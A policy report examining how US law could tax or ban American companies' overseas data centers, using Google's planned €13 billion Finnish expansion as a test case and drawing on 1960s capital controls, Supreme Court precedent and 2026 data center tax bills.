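# Legal and policy tools for a US tax or ban on American companies' overseas data centers

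## What Trump threatened and why it needs a law behind it

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. American technology companies run them on several continents and are building far larger ones because of the boom in artificial intelligence (AI), since AI systems take enormous computing power to train and run. On 20 November 2026, President Donald Trump said he would not let US companies build data centers in other countries. He then said they could, but would pay "a tremendous tax". He did not name a law, a tax rate or a starting date.

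A US president cannot levy a tax alone, and he can forbid a company to build something abroad only where a statute or the Constitution gives him that power. Several existing laws might give him part of the authority he needs, and Congress could write a new one. But the existing laws cover different things (money, chips, imports, federal contracts), and Congress wrote few of them with buildings in mind.

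In this report, an overseas data center is one outside the United States that a US company builds, owns or mainly uses. A US company is one whose main office, or whose ultimate parent's main office, is in the United States. The definition has to include use as well as ownership because some firms build data centers to rent them out. Reuters' *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026) named two American developers with sites overseas, Equinix and Digital Realty. If a law covered only owners, a company like Google could rent from a foreign landlord and keep using overseas data centers much as before.

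### Google's project in Finland

Google's plan to expand in Finland seems to have prompted Trump's threat. In September 2026 the company announced that it would invest at least €13 billion in data centers and other digital infrastructure there during 2027 and 2028. The money will go to Hamina, Kajaani, Muhos and Vaala, and the new capacity will run Google's own services, including Search, Maps, YouTube and its AI model Gemini, according to Telecompaper's *Google invests EUR 13 bln in Finnish data centre and infrastructure*. Hamina is an expansion and the other three sites are new. Evertiq's *Google to invest €13 billion in Finnish AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that this is Google's largest single investment in Europe. Google has also arranged 629 megawatts of new wind power, a 94-megawatt battery and a 22-year agreement for power from the Loviisa nuclear plant, according to Stanciuc's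 *Google will invest €13bn in four Finnish data centre sites* (2026).

This report tests every legal tool below against this project, partly because it is a hard case. Finland belongs to the European Union and NATO, so a law aimed at hostile countries fits it badly. Google will use the buildings itself, so there is no foreign customer to regulate. The spending falls in 2027 and 2028, so a construction tax that took effect in late 2028 would miss most of it unless Congress made the tax retroactive or taxed owning or running the buildings instead.

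### From "not happy" to "a tremendous tax"

Trump first objected on 14 September, in a Truth Social post. He wrote that Google wanted to build a massive plant in Finland only because it found permits too hard to get in the United States. He was "not happy" and wanted the company to change its thinking. The Finnish news agency STT carried the post in translation in *Trump* (2026). ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026) reports that he also called AI and data centers the strongest engine of economic growth in history, ahead of oil, gold and the internet. The passages reported by the two outlets contain no threat of a penalty.

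Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, told reporters in parliament the next day that he was not "very worried", according to Suopanki (2026), *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi* (in Finnish). Orpo said the investment was good for both countries, and he saw no possibility of Google pulling out because it had large contracts and commitments in place. He took the post as a message to an American audience, meant to spur the US to improve its own investment climate. That was a reasonable reading at that point, since Trump had only complained about one company's choice and asked it to reconsider.

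Two months after that complaint, Trump announced a general policy. He was speaking at the White House after a trip to Asia that included a summit with China's Xi Jinping and Russia's Vladimir Putin. Newsweek's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries." He immediately backed away from a ban, saying that if companies did so anyway, "they can. But we're going to put a tremendous tax on them." He also promised "tremendous penalties on companies that try". He called it a breaking story and admitted, "I haven't even said that to my people."

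Trump's one example was Finland. He did not name the company, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*, but his September post leaves little doubt which one he meant. He did not mention the option of paying to proceed when he discussed Finland. Semblen's *Trump Threatens Tax on Overseas Data Centers* (2026), a comparison of the press coverage, quotes him as saying of the Finnish plan, "we're not allowing that to happen".

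News outlets disagreed about what Trump had announced. Morales (2026), in *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* for Tom's Hardware, described the ban as the plan and the tax as something Trump was considering "in lieu of prohibition". Hale (2026), in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, also wrote of a ban. Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* for Axios, wrote that Trump would either block the companies from building or tax those that did. The Associated Press led with the tax. Trump's wording slightly favors a tax, since "they can" reverses the sentence before it, but his remark about Finland favors a ban. The transcript doesn't settle which he meant, and the legal difference is large.

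Trump's reason had also changed, from the difficulty of getting American permits in September to China in November. He said of data centers abroad that "China will take all of them", without explaining what China would take or how. He may have meant that Chinese firms would get the use of American chips, a worry that the Commerce Department had addressed four days earlier with a rule on chip exports and remote access. Or he may have meant that China would win the competition to host the data centers. The change matters legally because several of the statutes that a president might use require a finding about national security or a foreign threat, and difficulty with permits at home is neither. A company suing to stop the policy would surely cite the September post. That argument might fail, because courts usually defer to a president's stated security reasons, as the Supreme Court did in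 2018 when it upheld Trump's restrictions on travel from several countries.

### What has followed, and the first doubts

The White House published a summary of the briefing that repeats the data center remarks, according to Stan, but none of its releases that day set out a policy. No executive order, draft regulation or bill text appears to have been published by 6 December, and no later explanation from the Treasury or the Commerce Department has surfaced. Public responses from the companies and their trade groups are also hard to find. An agency could be drafting something privately. Daly and Cooper (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, that Trump gave no details of how he would enforce the idea.

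The earliest comments on feasibility were short, and all questioned whether Trump could impose the tax without Congress. Bragg observed that Congress has the constitutional authority to impose federal taxes, and that Trump had not said whether he would ask it for this one or try to use powers he already had. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) raised the same doubt. Getting approval from Congress would not be easy, because Democrats won control of the incoming Congress in the November midterms.

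Opposition in many American communities is also a practical obstacle to Trump's goal of having the companies build at home. Voters favored limiting development in 52 of 53 ballot measures on data centers in 13 states through November 2026, according to a count by the election reference site Ballotpedia that Bragg cited. Trump told communities to bargain: "Make them pay you, make them pay your community, but don't shut them off." The day before, the Senate had passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, which addresses the September complaint more directly than a tax would.

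Companies would also have reasons to build abroad even if they could get American permits. Developers put data centers near their users to cut delays in tasks such as payment processing, Reuters noted, and sending large volumes of data over long distances costs money. Some countries also require companies to process certain data locally. A penalty on overseas building would therefore move some projects to the United States, while others would go ahead abroad at a higher cost or not happen at all. The number in each group depends on the rate, which Trump has not given.

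### Tax, tariff, fee, fine and ban

Trump used "tax" and "penalties" interchangeably, as people often do in speech, but in law they are different acts with different requirements. The table shows how the main possibilities would apply to Finland.

| Legal act | What it is | What it would mean for Google in Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | A compulsory payment to the government, usually on lawful activity | Google may build, and owes money because it builds, owns or earns |
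| Tariff | A tax on goods entering the United States | Nothing on the building itself, which never crosses the US border |
| Fee | A charge for something the government provides, such as a license | Google pays for a permission, if some law requires one |
| Fine | A punishment for breaking a rule | Google pays only if a law already forbids what it did |
| Ban | A rule that makes the activity unlawful | Google must stop, and faces fines or prosecution if it continues |

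An excise tax falls on a particular act or purchase, while an income tax falls on profit. If Congress put a 10 percent excise tax on construction spending abroad, and all €13 billion of the Finnish plan counted as such spending, Google would owe €1.3 billion whether or not the sites ever made money. A higher income tax on foreign data centers would cost Google nothing until they made a profit. Before anyone could calculate the bill for "a tremendous tax," someone would have to decide who pays, on what amount, from what date and at what rate.

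The threat of "tremendous penalties on companies that try" makes legal sense only after a ban, because a court will not punish a company for breaking a rule that does not exist. A company that pays a tax, by contrast, has done nothing wrong. The difference would affect Google's power agreements in Finland. Google could keep them under a tax and pay more, but a ban might force it to abandon them and then argue with its suppliers over whether an American legal order excuses it from performing.

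Congress could get most of the effect of a ban by setting a tax so high that hardly anyone would continue the taxed activity, and courts have accepted such taxes. In *United States v. Sanchez* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld a federal tax of $100 an ounce on transfers of marijuana to unregistered buyers, which was plainly meant to stop the trade. The Court said that a tax remains valid even if it deters the activity being taxed.

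Officials cannot avoid these rules by calling a charge something else. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the case on President Obama's health insurance law, the Supreme Court upheld a payment that Congress had called a "penalty" as a tax, because it worked like one. Agencies have also faced legal trouble for collecting what amounts to a tax and calling it a fee. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Court considered fees that the Federal Communications Commission charged cable television companies. It read the agency's power to charge fees as limited to the value of a benefit to the company that paid, and warned that anything broader would bring the agency into taxing. The government gives Google no obvious service when Google builds in Kajaani. A "data center fee" would first have to be attached to a license requirement,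 and creating that requirement would take a law.

### Where a president's power has to come from

Both parts of Trump's threat start out as matters for Congress. Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power "to lay and collect Taxes, Duties, Imposts and Excises", which include tariffs. It also gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations, and a ban on building abroad would most naturally fall under that power.

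An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It can bind private companies too, but only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president the power to do so. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, a few hours before a national steel strike was to begin, President Harry Truman ordered the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman cited no statute authorizing the seizure. He argued that a wartime president had the power anyway, as commander in chief and head of the executive branch. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and found it in neither.

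Later courts have relied even more on a separate opinion in that case by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by their relation to Congress. A president's authority is strongest when Congress has authorized the act. When Congress has said nothing, the president's authority is uncertain and depends on the circumstances. It is weakest when the president acts against what Congress has decided, and the president can then win only if the Constitution gives the matter to the president alone. Jackson put Truman in this last category because Congress had passed laws on how the government could obtain factories and handle strikes, and Truman had used none of them.

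If Trump ordered Google to stop work at Muhos without citing a statute, his lawyers would stress the president's own powers in foreign affairs. They would probably quote *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Supreme Court described the president's role abroad very broadly. But Congress had passed a resolution authorizing the arms embargo at issue in that case, and in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) the Court declined to read the older decision as giving presidents unbounded power in foreign affairs. Truman lost even though the country was at war and the mills he seized were on American soil, making steel for the war. An order against offices and servers in an allied country, with no statute behind it, looks weaker still. An order to pay a tax would be even weaker, because the Constitution gives the president no share of the taxing power.

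Congress does not have to make every decision itself. It can delegate by passing a law that lets the president or an agency fill in details and act when certain conditions arise. The test for such laws dates from *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president adjust tariff rates to match differences in production costs, because Congress had supplied an "intelligible principle" for the president to follow. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), the Court refused to apply a stricter test to taxes, and it held to that position in 2025 in a case about charges on telephone companies. Congress could therefore pass a data center tax and leave part of the rate-setting to the Treasury, within limits.

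Trump's harder problem is that Congress must have delegated the power he wants to use. The Supreme Court has grown wary of officials who claim very large powers based on old or vague wording. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required "clear congressional authorization" before an agency could make a decision of great economic and political importance. A court could well apply the same test to a charge on every American company that builds computing capacity abroad.

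Executive orders usually open by invoking the authority of "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", and then list particular statutes. If Trump issues an order on overseas data centers, that list will show whether he has chosen a tax, a ban or something narrower, and which conditions his officials must meet before they can apply it to Google.

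## Two precedents from the 1960s: a tax on foreign securities and limits on investment abroad

In the 1960s the US government twice acted to curb American investment abroad. President John F. Kennedy asked Congress in 1963 to tax purchases of foreign stocks and bonds, and Congress passed the law more than a year later, after his death. In 1968 President Lyndon Johnson limited how much American companies could invest in their own foreign businesses. He used an executive order under a First World War statute, and the limits took effect the same day.

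Both presidents were worried about the balance of payments, the record of money flowing into and out of a country. At the time, the United States promised to sell gold to foreign governments at $35 an ounce. When Americans spent, lent and invested more abroad than foreigners sent back, foreign central banks accumulated the extra dollars and could exchange them for gold. Six years of deficits had reduced the country's gold reserve by more than $7 billion, according to the Senate Finance Committee's report on Kennedy's bill, *Interest Equalization Tax Act* (1964).

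### Kennedy's tax

Foreign companies and governments were raising more and more money in New York because long-term interest rates were lower there than in most of Europe. In his *Special Message to the Congress on Balance of Payments* of 18 July, Kennedy (1963) considered three ways to slow this. He rejected raising American interest rates, which he said would increase unemployment, and direct controls on capital, which he called "contrary to our basic precept of free markets". He recommended a tax that would add about one percentage point a year to foreigners' cost of raising money in the United States.

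Congress passed the *Interest Equalization Tax Act* (1964), which became law on 2 September 1964. It was an excise tax, and the American buyer paid it once, at the time of purchase. The rate was 15 percent of the value of a foreign stock. For bonds and other debts it depended on how long the borrower had left to repay. The law had seventeen steps, of which these are a sample:

| Time left until repayment | Tax, as a share of the debt's value |
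|---|---|
| Under 3 years | None |
| 3 to 3½ years | 2.75% |
| 5½ to 6½ years | 5.10% |
| 9½ to 10½ years | 7.70% |
| 18½ to 21½ years | 12.25% |
| 28½ years or more | 15.00% |

These rates look high for a difference of one percentage point, but a bond pays interest every year and the buyer paid the tax only once. The Senate Finance Committee gave the example of a foreigner borrowing $100,000 for ten years at 5 percent. An extra point of interest would cost the borrower $1,000 a year, or $10,000 in all. Money due later is worth less than money due now, and at about the going interest rate those ten payments were worth roughly $7,700 on the first day. The tax was therefore $7,700, and the committee expected lenders to pass it on to the borrower. For a debt lasting *n* years at interest rate *r*, the calculation is:

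tax rate = 1% × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) ÷ *r*

With *r* at 5 percent, this gives 7.7 percent for ten years and 15.0 percent for 28½ years, as in the table. Stocks have no repayment date, so they were taxed at the rate for the longest bonds.

The committee expected the tax to raise at most $30 million a year and improve the balance of payments by at least $1.25 billion. The tax was meant to stop purchases of foreign securities, so lower revenue meant it was working better.

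The tax had broad exemptions. It exempted ordinary bank loans at first, as well as many export credits and any foreign security bought from another American. It also exempted direct investment, meaning investment in a foreign business in which the American held at least 10 percent of the voting power. Kennedy had explained that spending on plants abroad seemed to have leveled off, while purchases of securities were still climbing. Congress did not let Americans avoid the tax by setting up a foreign company mainly to buy the taxed securities.

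Canada got special treatment that Kennedy's message had not mentioned. The act let the president exempt a country's new securities if taxing them would threaten the international monetary system. The Treasury told the committee that it would recommend this only for Canada, whose capital market was closely tied to the American one. The committee wanted the exemption cut back if Canadian borrowing rose above its historical level.

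### A tax that worked before it was law

Kennedy had asked Congress to apply the tax from the date of his message but exempt purchases that buyers had already committed to. Congress largely adopted that starting date, applying the tax retroactively from 19 July 1963 for most purchases and from 17 August for securities listed on American exchanges. The committee wrote that a later date would have led to a rush of purchases before the tax took effect.

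Markets adjusted long before the vote. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1970) described in a later case how the Toronto Stock Exchange ran a separate market because of the proposed tax, with specially colored order slips and a "z" on the ticker tape. By the committee's figures, Americans' purchases of new foreign securities fell 73 percent while the tax was still a bill, from $999 million in the first half of 1963 to $270 million in the second half. The committee was arguing for the bill and had reason to credit it with the whole drop, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise.

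Much of the money shifted to long-term bank loans, which the tax did not yet cover. Such lending to foreigners rose from $127 million in 1962 to an annual rate of about $1.2 billion in early 1964. The act had given the president standby power to tax bank loans, and Johnson used it in February 1965 for loans of a year or more, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Interest Equalization Tax Extension Act of 1965* (1965). Congress then extended the tax to other debts of one to three years.

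Kennedy had proposed the tax as a temporary measure to end after 1965, but Congress kept renewing it. The Senate Finance Committee's *Interest Equalization Tax Extension Act of 1967* (1967) reported that purchases of the taxed securities had fallen substantially. Congress later let the president adjust the rate within limits, and Johnson used that power to raise the top rate to 18.75 percent. By 1973 the tax was equal to three quarters of a percentage point of interest, according to the committee's *Interest Equalization Tax Extension Act of 1973* (1973). Nixon's *Executive Order 11766* (1974) cut every rate to zero on 29 January 1974, and the law lapsed that summer.

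### Johnson's limits on companies

Kennedy's tax exempted direct investment, and from 1965 the Commerce Department asked companies to limit it voluntarily, with modest results. After Britain devalued the pound in late 1967 and confidence in the dollar fell, the government decided it needed something stronger (Ellicott, 1969, *United States Controls on Foreign Direct Investment*). On January 1, 1968, Johnson signed *Executive Order 11387* (1968). It applied to anyone under US jurisdiction who owned 10 percent or more of a foreign business, so it covered roughly the investments that Kennedy's tax had exempted. These investors needed authorization from the secretary of commerce to transfer capital abroad. The secretary could also order companies to bring foreign profits and bank deposits home.

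Johnson had thus adopted the kind of direct control that Kennedy had rejected. The Commerce Department issued detailed regulations the same day and created an Office of Foreign Direct Investments to run them. The office did not review every project. It gave each company an annual ceiling for each of three groups of countries, based on what the company had invested there in 1965 and 1966. Piquet (1968), in *Restricting Private Direct Investment Abroad to Narrow the Balance-of-Payments Deficit*, a memo written at the Library of Congress a week after the order, set out the first version:

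| Group | Countries | Yearly ceiling, as a share of the company's 1965–66 average |
|---|---|---|
| A | Less developed countries | 110% |
| B | Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and oil producers | 65% |
| C | Most other countries, including nearly all of continental Western Europe | 35%, from reinvested profits only |

The regulations soon exempted investment in Canada entirely, and by 1969 a company could use its group C allowance for new capital as well as for profits.

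Profits kept abroad counted toward a company's investment ceiling. If a French subsidiary spent its profits on a new factory, the rules treated the parent's share as new investment, because the parent could have taken that money home as dividends. For a company with successful foreign subsidiaries, these profits could use up most of the ceiling. Ellicott doubted that it was wise to treat them like capital leaving the country.

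Suppose an American manufacturer's only business in group B was a British subsidiary, and it had invested an average of $20 million a year there in 1965 and 1966. Its ceiling was 65 percent of that, or $13 million. In 1969 the subsidiary earns $12 million and pays the parent $4 million in dividends, so it has reinvested $8 million. The parent also wants to send $9 million for a new plant. Its direct investment for the year would be:

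($12 million − $4 million) + $9 million = $17 million

The company is $4 million over its limit. It can take another $4 million in dividends, put $4 million less into the plant, or borrow $4 million long-term abroad, since the rules subtracted such borrowing from the total. If it had the same history in a group A country, its ceiling would have been $22 million and it would have stayed within it. In West Germany, a group C country, it could have invested at most $7 million, and the $8 million of reinvested profit alone would have exceeded that limit.

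Companies that fared badly under this formula had alternatives. In 1969 a company could choose a flat worldwide allowance of $1 million, or 30 percent of its foreign subsidiaries' profits from the year before, calculated separately for each group. By 1973 those figures had risen to $6 million and 40 percent, according to *The Foreign Direct Investment Regulations, 1973* (1973), a comment in the San Diego Law Review. Companies could also apply for individual permission. Ellicott cites testimony that the office handled 1,259 such applications in 1968 and rejected only 98 outright.

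The law provided for severe criminal penalties, but the office preferred settlements and administrative orders. A violator could lose part of its future allowance or have to withdraw money already invested. Most larger investors had to file quarterly and annual reports, which gave the government a detailed view of their foreign operations. The San Diego comment suggested that watching and regulating multinational companies might have become the program's real purpose by 1973.

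### What the limits did to investment

The administration wanted to cut the net outflow for direct investment by $1 billion in 1968, from $3.7 billion the year before. The reported reduction was more than $2 billion. But the trade surplus shrank from about $3.5 billion to $90 million that year, which more than cancelled the gain.

American companies kept building abroad. Ellicott, a lawyer who sat on an advisory committee to the office, wrote that almost all of them could carry out their planned foreign investments in 1968 because foreign financing was available. Many set up finance subsidiaries, some in the Netherlands Antilles, to sell bonds to European investors, which let them build factories in Europe without sending dollars from the United States. Ellicott thought the controls were tolerable only as long as foreign credit lasted. He also worried that the debts would prolong the controls,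 because repaying the debts counted as new investment.

Kennedy's tax had already given foreign borrowers a reason to raise dollars outside New York. Their main alternative was the Eurobond market, in which banks, chiefly in London, sold dollar bonds to investors outside the United States. Accounts of the market usually begin with a $15 million bond for Autostrade, an Italian motorway company, in early July 1963, about two weeks before Kennedy's message. The tax therefore did not create the market, but it made New York more expensive for many of the borrowers that Eurobond banks wanted. The 1968 limits then led American companies to borrow in the Eurobond market too, and the business stayed in London after the controls ended.

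Economists had trouble measuring the total effect. Several studies examined particular flows, but Kwack's *A Note on the Balance of Payments Effects of the U.S. Capital Controls Programs* noted that nobody had estimated how much the programs improved the overall balance of payments, or for how long. Piquet expected the 1968 limits to help in the short run and hurt later. From 1954 to 1966, American companies sent $24.8 billion abroad for direct investment and received $41.7 billion in earnings. Their foreign subsidiaries also bought American equipment and supplies. His comparison overstates how fast a new factory pays for itself, because it sets new spending against income from all earlier investment, but his argument is sound about the direction of the effect. EBSCO's reference article on the limits describes any benefit as short-lived. The Nixon administration dropped the limits in the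 same week as the tax, as TIME's *Capital* reported.

### The wartime law behind the order

Section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 (TWEA) let Johnson act without Congress. *The Foreign Direct Investment Regulations* (Garson and Miller, 1970) traces how a measure against wartime enemies came to cover an American company's investments in friendly countries. The original law applied only in war. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the banks during the Depression, though the country was at peace. Three days later he sent Congress a banking bill that approved what he had done and extended section 5(b) to any national emergency a president declared. Both houses passed the bill that day, although senators complained that they had no printed copies.

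Congress widened the section again in 1940 and 1941. By then a president could regulate or prohibit payments abroad and "transactions involving any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof" had an interest. The act did not define an emergency or say when one ended. Johnson relied on the emergency President Truman had proclaimed in December 1950, after China entered the Korean War, instead of declaring a new one.

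Garson and Miller thought this improper. They argued that Congress had given presidents these powers for crises too sudden for legislation, and that the country had run payments deficits for years. The attorney general disagreed in a letter that the secretary of commerce had requested after criticism from businesses. Judges might well have sided with the government. In *Sardino v. Federal Reserve Bank* (1966), a case about the Cuba embargo, a federal appeals court refused to second-guess the president on whether the 1950 emergency continued. The opposite view had some support in *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), where the Supreme Court said that a law based on an emergency may lapse when the emergency ends.

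No court seems to have ruled on whether the investment limits were lawful. *The Foreign Direct Investment Regulations, 1973* found no court decision of any kind on them, two months before they ended. Companies that could borrow in Europe had little to gain from a lawsuit, and many wanted a strong dollar themselves. The closest ruling concerned imports. In 1975 an appeals court held that section 5(b) had authorized President Nixon's temporary import surcharge of 1971, as *Alcan Sales, Div. of Alcan Aluminum Corp. v. United States* later recounted. Johnson's order is therefore better evidence that a president once imposed such limits than that he had the legal authority to do so.

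It is an even weaker guide to current powers because Congress divided the law in 1977, confining section 5(b) to wartime and passing the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for other emergencies, with similar language and new conditions. Existing embargoes could continue under the old law, so the Supreme Court was still interpreting section 5(b) in *Regan v. Wald* (1984), a dispute over travel to Cuba. Johnson's order stayed on the books, without effect, until President Reagan revoked it in February 1986, according to the National Archives' *Executive Orders Disposition Tables*.

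### The same rules applied to Google in Finland

Kennedy's tax would not have applied to Google's plan, because the act exempted direct investment, which includes a company putting money into its own Finnish subsidiary. A tax on overseas data centers would have to cover this kind of investment, which Kennedy deliberately exempted. Finland was also exempt as an "economically less developed" country, whose securities Americans could buy tax-free. Johnson's updated list of these countries, in *Executive Order 11285* (1966), included every country except those he named, and a copy of the order held by the World Bank shows that Finland was not one of the exceptions.

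Trump also has less to gain than Kennedy did from an announcement alone. Kennedy published his rates, exemptions and starting date on the first day, and buyers of foreign securities thought Congress would probably agree. Google has no tax rate to budget for, and the other party controls the incoming Congress.

Johnson's limits would have covered Google's spending in Finland. Because they were based on past spending, they would have been hard on any fast-growing industry, though the effect would have depended on the country group. Piquet's memo named Finland and Greece as exceptions to the strict rule for continental Europe, which suggests that Finland got the 110 percent ceiling. If Google spends its €13 billion evenly over 2027 and 2028, it will invest €6.5 billion a year. To stay within a 110 percent ceiling, it would need a past average of about €5.9 billion a year across the whole country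 group. Under the 35 percent ceiling that applied to West Germany, it would need about €18.6 billion a year.

The old limits were meant to protect the US gold reserve. The United States stopped selling gold to foreign governments in 1971, so dollars spent in Finland can no longer reduce that reserve. Trump has instead talked about permits and China, and a new order would need an emergency that fits one of those reasons.

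Even with a valid emergency, copying the 1968 rules would probably not stop Google from building data centers in Finland. Google could sell long-term bonds to European investors, subtract the proceeds from the investment counted against its limit, and keep building, much as American manufacturers did. Johnson could accept that result because he was trying to keep dollars in the United States. Since Trump wants the data centers themselves built there, he would have to restrict construction abroad regardless of where the money came from, which Johnson never tried to do.

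## A new tax passed by Congress

Congress has the taxing power that Trump lacks, so a new statute is the most secure way to create his "tremendous tax". Congress could set any rate and could tax direct investment, which Kennedy's tax did not cover.

No such bill has surfaced so far, and statements about Trump's idea from members of the two tax-writing committees, House Ways and Means and Senate Finance, are hard to find. The lawmakers who proposed data center taxes in 2026 were mostly worried about sites in the United States. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes several of their plans, including one from Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee. It also quotes three analysts at the Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, who complained that two of the plans ignored investment abroad, an omission that "may have the practical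 effect of driving data center investment overseas". Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) collects proposals for local, state and federal governments, and none of its 34 headings is a tax on building abroad.

The domestic proposals are still useful models, because their authors had to decide what a data center is and who should pay for it.

### What to tax

The table applies four possible taxes to Google's plan in Finland. Apart from the €13 billion, the figures are assumptions chosen to show the scale.

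| What Congress taxes | Assumptions | What Google owes |
|---|---|---|
| Construction spending | 25% of €13 billion | €3.25 billion, once |
| Value of installed chips | 25%, with half the €13 billion going to chips | About €1.6 billion, and more when Google replaces them |
| Yearly computing capacity | €100 per kilowatt, with sites drawing 1 gigawatt | €100 million a year |
| Yearly receipts | 3% of €2.16 billion | About €65 million a year |

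A tax on construction spending would be closest to what Trump said, since he threatened companies that build. It would come due quickly, with Google owing about €1.6 billion a year if it spends evenly over 2027 and 2028. But Google's spending figure covers data centers and other digital infrastructure, and if a third of it fell outside the law's definition, the two-year total would drop to about €2.2 billion. Congress would also have to decide whether installing new chips in an old building counts as construction. If installation didn't count, a company could put up a cheap shell before the tax began and fill it with expensive hardware later.

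A tax on chips would fit Trump's remark about China better, if he meant that Chinese firms would get to use American hardware. It would also cover upgrades to existing sites. But valuing the chips would be harder than adding up construction invoices. Google designs many of its own AI chips, called TPUs, and the price it pays its manufacturers leaves out much of the design cost. Chips also lose value fast, so a yearly tax on their current value would shrink unless the company kept buying new ones.

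Capacity is easier to measure if Congress uses electricity as a stand-in for computing. Virginia's state senate considered a fee of $35 to $45 per kilowatt on data centers' diesel generators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). US Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon introduced the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026), which would charge data centers 1 cent for each kilowatt-hour they use. A site drawing a steady gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would owe $87.6 million a year and take decades to pay as much as it would under a 25 percent construction tax. A capacity tax would also reach sites that companies built long before Trump objected to them.

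Wyden's plan taxes receipts, the money an operator takes in. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) calls for a "low single-digit rate" on US sites. A company like Google poses an obvious problem for such a tax, because it uses much of its computing itself and sends itself no bill. For the largest companies, the staff would therefore calculate a minimum level of receipts from costs:

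minimum receipts = (yearly share of asset costs + yearly running costs) × (1 + profit markup)

Suppose a similar tax covered Finland, and Google spread its €13 billion over ten years, spent another €500 million a year on running costs and had a markup of 20 percent. Its minimum receipts would be (€1.3 billion + €0.5 billion) × 1.2, or €2.16 billion a year. A 3 percent tax on that would raise the cost of the Finnish sites but be far too small to stop them.

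### Which buildings count

Trump spoke of data centers in general, but his reference to China suggests he may care most about AI. Deutscher (2026), in *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*, pointed out that nobody knows which sites would qualify if the tax covered only AI data centers. Cloud companies such as Amazon run foreign sites that hold many AI chips and also do ordinary computing. Some of those sites are older than large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Google's site in Hamina, for example, opened in 2011.

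Senator Mark Warner of Virginia's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would take a tax break away from AI data centers. To count as one, a site must contain at least one graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI work, and at least 20 percent of the site must be "used for developing or operating artificial intelligence".

Copying this definition into an overseas tax would cause problems. The bill defines a GPU as a circuit designed to speed up image rendering, graphics and parallel computation. Google's TPUs do not render images, so a Finnish data center full of them might contain no GPUs under this definition and escape the tax. The bill also does not specify whether the 20 percent refers to floor space, electricity or computing time. Its definition of AI, taken from a 2020 law, covers machine-based systems that make predictions or recommendations.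 That would seem to include the software that suggests the next video on YouTube, so a site that had never run a chatbot could pass the 20 percent mark. Warner also exempts buildings with a high environmental rating, which is a sensible incentive at home but would give companies an easy way to avoid a tax meant to keep them from building abroad.

Congress could avoid most of this by leaving AI out of the definition. Salinas's bill covers any facility that mainly holds equipment for processing, storing or transmitting digital information and can draw more than 1 megawatt. But a definition this broad would also cover ordinary cloud storage, and probably much of the data center portion of Amazon's plan to invest €18 billion in Germany next year, which Deutscher also mentions.

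The Finance Committee staff start with a similarly broad definition, then remove internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments and small local operators. They also exempt the share of a site's assets that dates from before 2024. A data center with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would get a 20 percent reduction. The largest companies would not get this relief, so under the same rule Google would pay on both the old and new parts of Hamina.

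### The parent, the subsidiary and the landlord

Congress would do better to tax the American parent than the Finnish subsidiary. In *Cook v. Tait* (1924), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on an American citizen's income from property in Mexico, where he lived, because the power to tax citizens extends beyond the country's borders. The same reasoning supports taxing an American corporation for what it does abroad. The parent also has bank accounts and buildings that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can reach, while foreign courts generally refuse to enforce another country's tax claims.

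The law would have to count spending by every subsidiary a parent company controls, or the parent could avoid the tax by building through one. It would also need its own definition of an American company. Federal tax law usually classifies a corporation by where it is organized, so a firm run from California but incorporated in Ireland could count as foreign. A test based on the location of the main office would cover such a firm.

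The more serious weakness is that companies could reduce or avoid the tax by renting. If a developer with no American owners built the sites in Kajaani and Muhos and leased all the space to Google for twenty years, a tax on construction by American companies would not apply to the developer. If the developer spent €5 billion of the total on the buildings and Google spent the other €8 billion on equipment, Google's tax would fall from €3.25 billion to €2 billion. If the developer also bought the equipment and sold Google computing time, Google would owe nothing.

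The Finance Committee staff anticipated such arrangements, including contracts in which a technology company promises to lease every server before the data center is built. They would apply their minimum-receipts formula wherever one big customer uses more than half of a site's services. In their example, a big customer spends at least $2 billion a year on data center services. They would also look at loans and guarantees that give a company control without ownership.

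A construction tax could use the same idea by treating Google as having spent a share of the developer's money equal to the share of capacity Google reserves. If Google reserved all the capacity, it would owe the full €3.25 billion again. A proportional rule is safer than a cutoff at half, because a company could avoid a cutoff by renting 49 percent of several buildings. The Treasury would also need to know what the developer spent, and a Finnish firm has no duty to tell it. Congress could let the IRS estimate the cost from the site's power capacity unless Google produced the records.

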